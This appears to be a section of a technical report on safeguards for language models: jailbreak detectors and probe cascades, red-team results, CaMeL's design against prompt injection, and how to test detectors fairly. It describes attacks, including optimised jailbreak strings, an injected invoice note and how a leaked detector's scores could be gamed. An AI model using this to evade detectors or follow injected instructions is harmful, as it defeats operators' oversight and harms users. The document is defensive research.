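Prompt injections are harder to monitor because the account belongs to the victim, and the attacker may send each attempt to a different person from a different address. To link these attempts, the operator would have to compare what many users' assistants read, which raises privacy problems. Monitoring also does little against an attacker who searches for inputs that work on a private copy of the detector.

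A system can respond to a flag by holding the user to a stricter standard, without banning them or necessarily refusing their request. In its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This limits the extra refusals to a few people.

Jain and colleagues suggest having another model paraphrase suspicious prompts before the protected model answers them. A harmless question should mostly keep its meaning, while an optimised string may lose the exact tokens that made it work. Paraphrasing can make answers worse, so they think it is most realistic when combined with a detector, where it reduces the effect of a false alarm. They also suggest using perplexity filters to identify malicious users, which requires less accuracy than deciding whether to answer.

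### Anthropic's detectors

Anthropic has made the strongest case that detectors can work well while their weights are private. Sharma and colleagues began with a *constitution*, a list of plain-English rules about what the detectors should allow and block. For example, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote requests and answers that fitted each rule, and the researchers varied them by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one detector for inputs and another for outputs on these examples.

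The constitution also makes the detectors easier to replace. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data without asking people to label thousands of examples. This is useful because Anthropic's security depends partly on keeping the current weights secret.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and nobody got more than six answered in about as much detail as that model gives.

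The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version. This version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the detectors and 14% without them. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, so they don't show how well the practical version would resist human attackers.

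Cunningham and colleagues later tested a pair of input and output detectors of this kind, with the threshold set to keep false alarms low enough for practical use. Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange detector, which reads the answer together with the prompt, after 100 hours.

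Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation the system needs with a *two-stage cascade*. A detector about a third the size of the main one checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to the main one.

In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, which reads the activations that the protected model computes anyway as it generates its answer. At each token, the probe calculates

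p(harmful) = σ(W · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, W is a list of trained weights, b is a trained constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate detector with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion operations.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If a harmful answer opens with a harmless paragraph, ordinary training would teach the probe to find that paragraph suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

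weight of token t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_i)

where z_t is the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum covers all the scored tokens. With scores of −3, −1 and 4 at three positions, the third gets over 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening then hardly affects training. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the probe learns to avoid it.

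When the probe's score is high enough, a detector fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × detector's score

The next table compares the four systems. Costs are relative to the input and output pair.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
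| Input and output pair | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange detector | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in compute is well supported, but the ranking by robustness is less certain. One success in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older pair's rate of 0.019. The testers also faced different questions and incentives in different rounds.

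The new design can't have caused most of the drop in refusals from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, because the older pair refused only 0.073% of queries in the newer comparison. The final system's figure comes from a *shadow deployment*, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results.

### What Anthropic's testers could not try

The testers were skilled, but they attacked by sending queries through an API and didn't have the weights. We therefore can't infer from their results how long the system would last against someone who did, and we can infer little about its resistance to long automated searches. McKenzie and colleagues had warned that a time-limited human test could severely overestimate security, and UK AISI's automated attack later got past Anthropic's deployed detector.

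A leak might weaken the final system less than it would an ordinary text detector. A thief who took only the Haiku-based detector couldn't compute the probe's score, which requires the protected Claude model's activations. But a low enough detector score could still outweigh a high probe score. If the system blocks at combined scores above 0 and the probe gives an exchange a score of 4, a detector score below about −4.9 would let the exchange through. Blocking whenever either score was high would prevent this, but would also produce more false alarms.

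Combining different kinds of detector may also help. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and a separate detector disagreed more often about how to rank jailbreak attempts than two separate detectors did, and that combining them let fewer attacks through than either did alone. But they tested this on about 7,000 saved exchanges, none of which had been optimised against the combination. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several detectors combined. Most of those detectors were similar small classifiers trained on similar data, so a more varied combination could do better, but it would also need testing against adaptive attacks.

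Exchange detectors, which read the prompt and answer together, also involve a trade-off. They can catch coded answers that make no sense without the question, but a string in the prompt that fools the input detector might also fool them. McKenzie and colleagues kept the user's prompt away from their output detector to avoid that risk. Anthropic accepted the risk to catch coded answers, and its tests support that choice against attackers without the weights. An attacker with the weights could optimise the prompt directly against the exchange detector, so the balance might be different.

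OpenAI also uses detectors as one layer among several. *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals trained into the model, detectors around it, and later analysis of traffic to find and disrupt abuse. With GPT-5.6, the company added detectors that read activations to catch misuse for hacking. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI was already using a cascade in 2025, in which a filter that needed little compute looked for dangerous topics and passed them to a detector that needed more.

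### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A designer can also assume that an attacker will sometimes fool both the detector and the model, and limit the damage. The simplest way is to give the model less power. An assistant that can draft payments but needs the user to approve each one is less dangerous than one that can send money on its own, even when an attacker's email fools it.

Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that takes this approach further. Its designs restrict agents in order to "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". In 2023, Willison had proposed the *dual LLM pattern*, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text.

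Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built on that pattern with their system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL has a planning model that sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second, *quarantined* model extracts information from untrusted material, but can't use tools or give the planning model instructions. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

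For example, a user might ask the assistant to email the total of their latest invoice to their accountant. The program would then have four steps:

1. Find the latest invoice in the inbox.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the total.
3. Look up the accountant's address in the user's contacts.
4. Email the total to that address.

If an invoice contains a note saying that company policy requires the assistant to delete a file, CaMeL does not delete it, because the planning model wrote the program before any model read the invoice. This defence does not depend on recognising the note as an attack, which a detector might well fail to do because the note looks like routine office business.

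The attacker can still change the information that the quarantined model extracts. If the accountant's address came from the invoice, for instance, the attacker could replace it with their own. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy, which could forbid sending private data to an address taken from an email.

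This protection doesn't depend on secrecy, so it comes much closer to Kerckhoffs's standard than any trained detector does. An attacker with the weights of every model in the system can make the quarantined model return anything they like, but can't make the interpreter run a step that isn't in the program or ignore a policy.

The guarantee has limits. In the example, the attacker could still make the quarantined model report the wrong total, and no rule about addresses would stop the assistant from emailing it. The guarantee also depends on the policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun with its policy checks switched off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded with the model MiMo-v2.5. Two other attacks succeeded on a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model had written a program that would carry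 out whatever the file said, which gave control back to the attacker.

With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the reruns. But in the original evaluation, one injection succeeded because the user asked the assistant to make a payment as directed by a document that the attacker had written. CaMeL's designers consider this outside the scope of their defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that several independently designed systems leave similar cases unsolved, and treats them as a limit of the whole approach. If a user tells an assistant to obey a document, tracking where the instructions came from can't show whether the user would object to them.

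Assessments of the loss in usefulness differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and expects it to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that usefulness collapsed in its reruns when the policy checks were on. Because that paper also presents a rival system, Randori, which it says is almost as secure without the loss, an independent comparison would be valuable. Anyone choosing between such systems needs security and usefulness measured under the same policy.

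Some of this design's drawbacks are hard to avoid. A user who asks an assistant to "deal with whatever is in my inbox" wants it to decide what to do after reading the messages, and a program written beforehand can't anticipate them all. Systems with several agents add another complication. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* gives the example of an injection hidden in a database, which one agent reads and passes to its supervising agent. Both have to treat the text as untrusted, even though the supervising agent received it from another agent in the system.

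Restricting the actions a model can take does little against jailbreaks, because the harmful result is usually the answer itself. An operator can limit who gets detailed answers on dangerous subjects, but has to rely more on detectors and the model's own refusals than it would against prompt injections.

### Testing a detector fairly

A fair test starts with attackers who have the weights and know the whole design, even if the operator plans to keep both secret. Testers can then repeat the test without the weights, using the same goal and a similar amount of effort. The difference between the two results is a rough measure of how much protection would disappear if the detector leaked. A company that tests only through its public interface can't estimate this.

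The test should include several kinds of attacker. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defence in the system, and that researchers try to break their own defences by hand. They warn developers not to build a defence around any one automated attack, since it may still fail against another. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra still resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which can catch old weaknesses that return. It also ran new automated attacks, because repeating the old ones can't reveal new weaknesses.

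Testers should compare detectors at the same false-positive rate, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The measured rate depends on which harmless texts they use. Cunningham and colleagues set their first two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's real traffic. An operator should therefore measure false positives on its own traffic.

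An attack should count as successful only if it gets past the detector and gets the attacker what they wanted from the protected model. Testers also need to run the same measurement without the detector, to see how much protection it adds. They often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and an optimised string can fool that model too. McKenzie and colleagues removed the strings aimed at the output detector before giving the answers to the judge model. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

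The test should cover the whole system that users will interact with, because testing the detector alone can miss faults elsewhere. During the first trial of Anthropic's detectors, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the detector had flagged the answers correctly, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

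Finally, testers should report how many queries and hours and how much computing power the attackers used, and how that compares with what a real attacker could use. Nasr and colleagues argue that such a test can never prove a defence robust. It can show at most that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed. A report of zero successful attacks therefore means little unless it also describes who tried and what resources they had.
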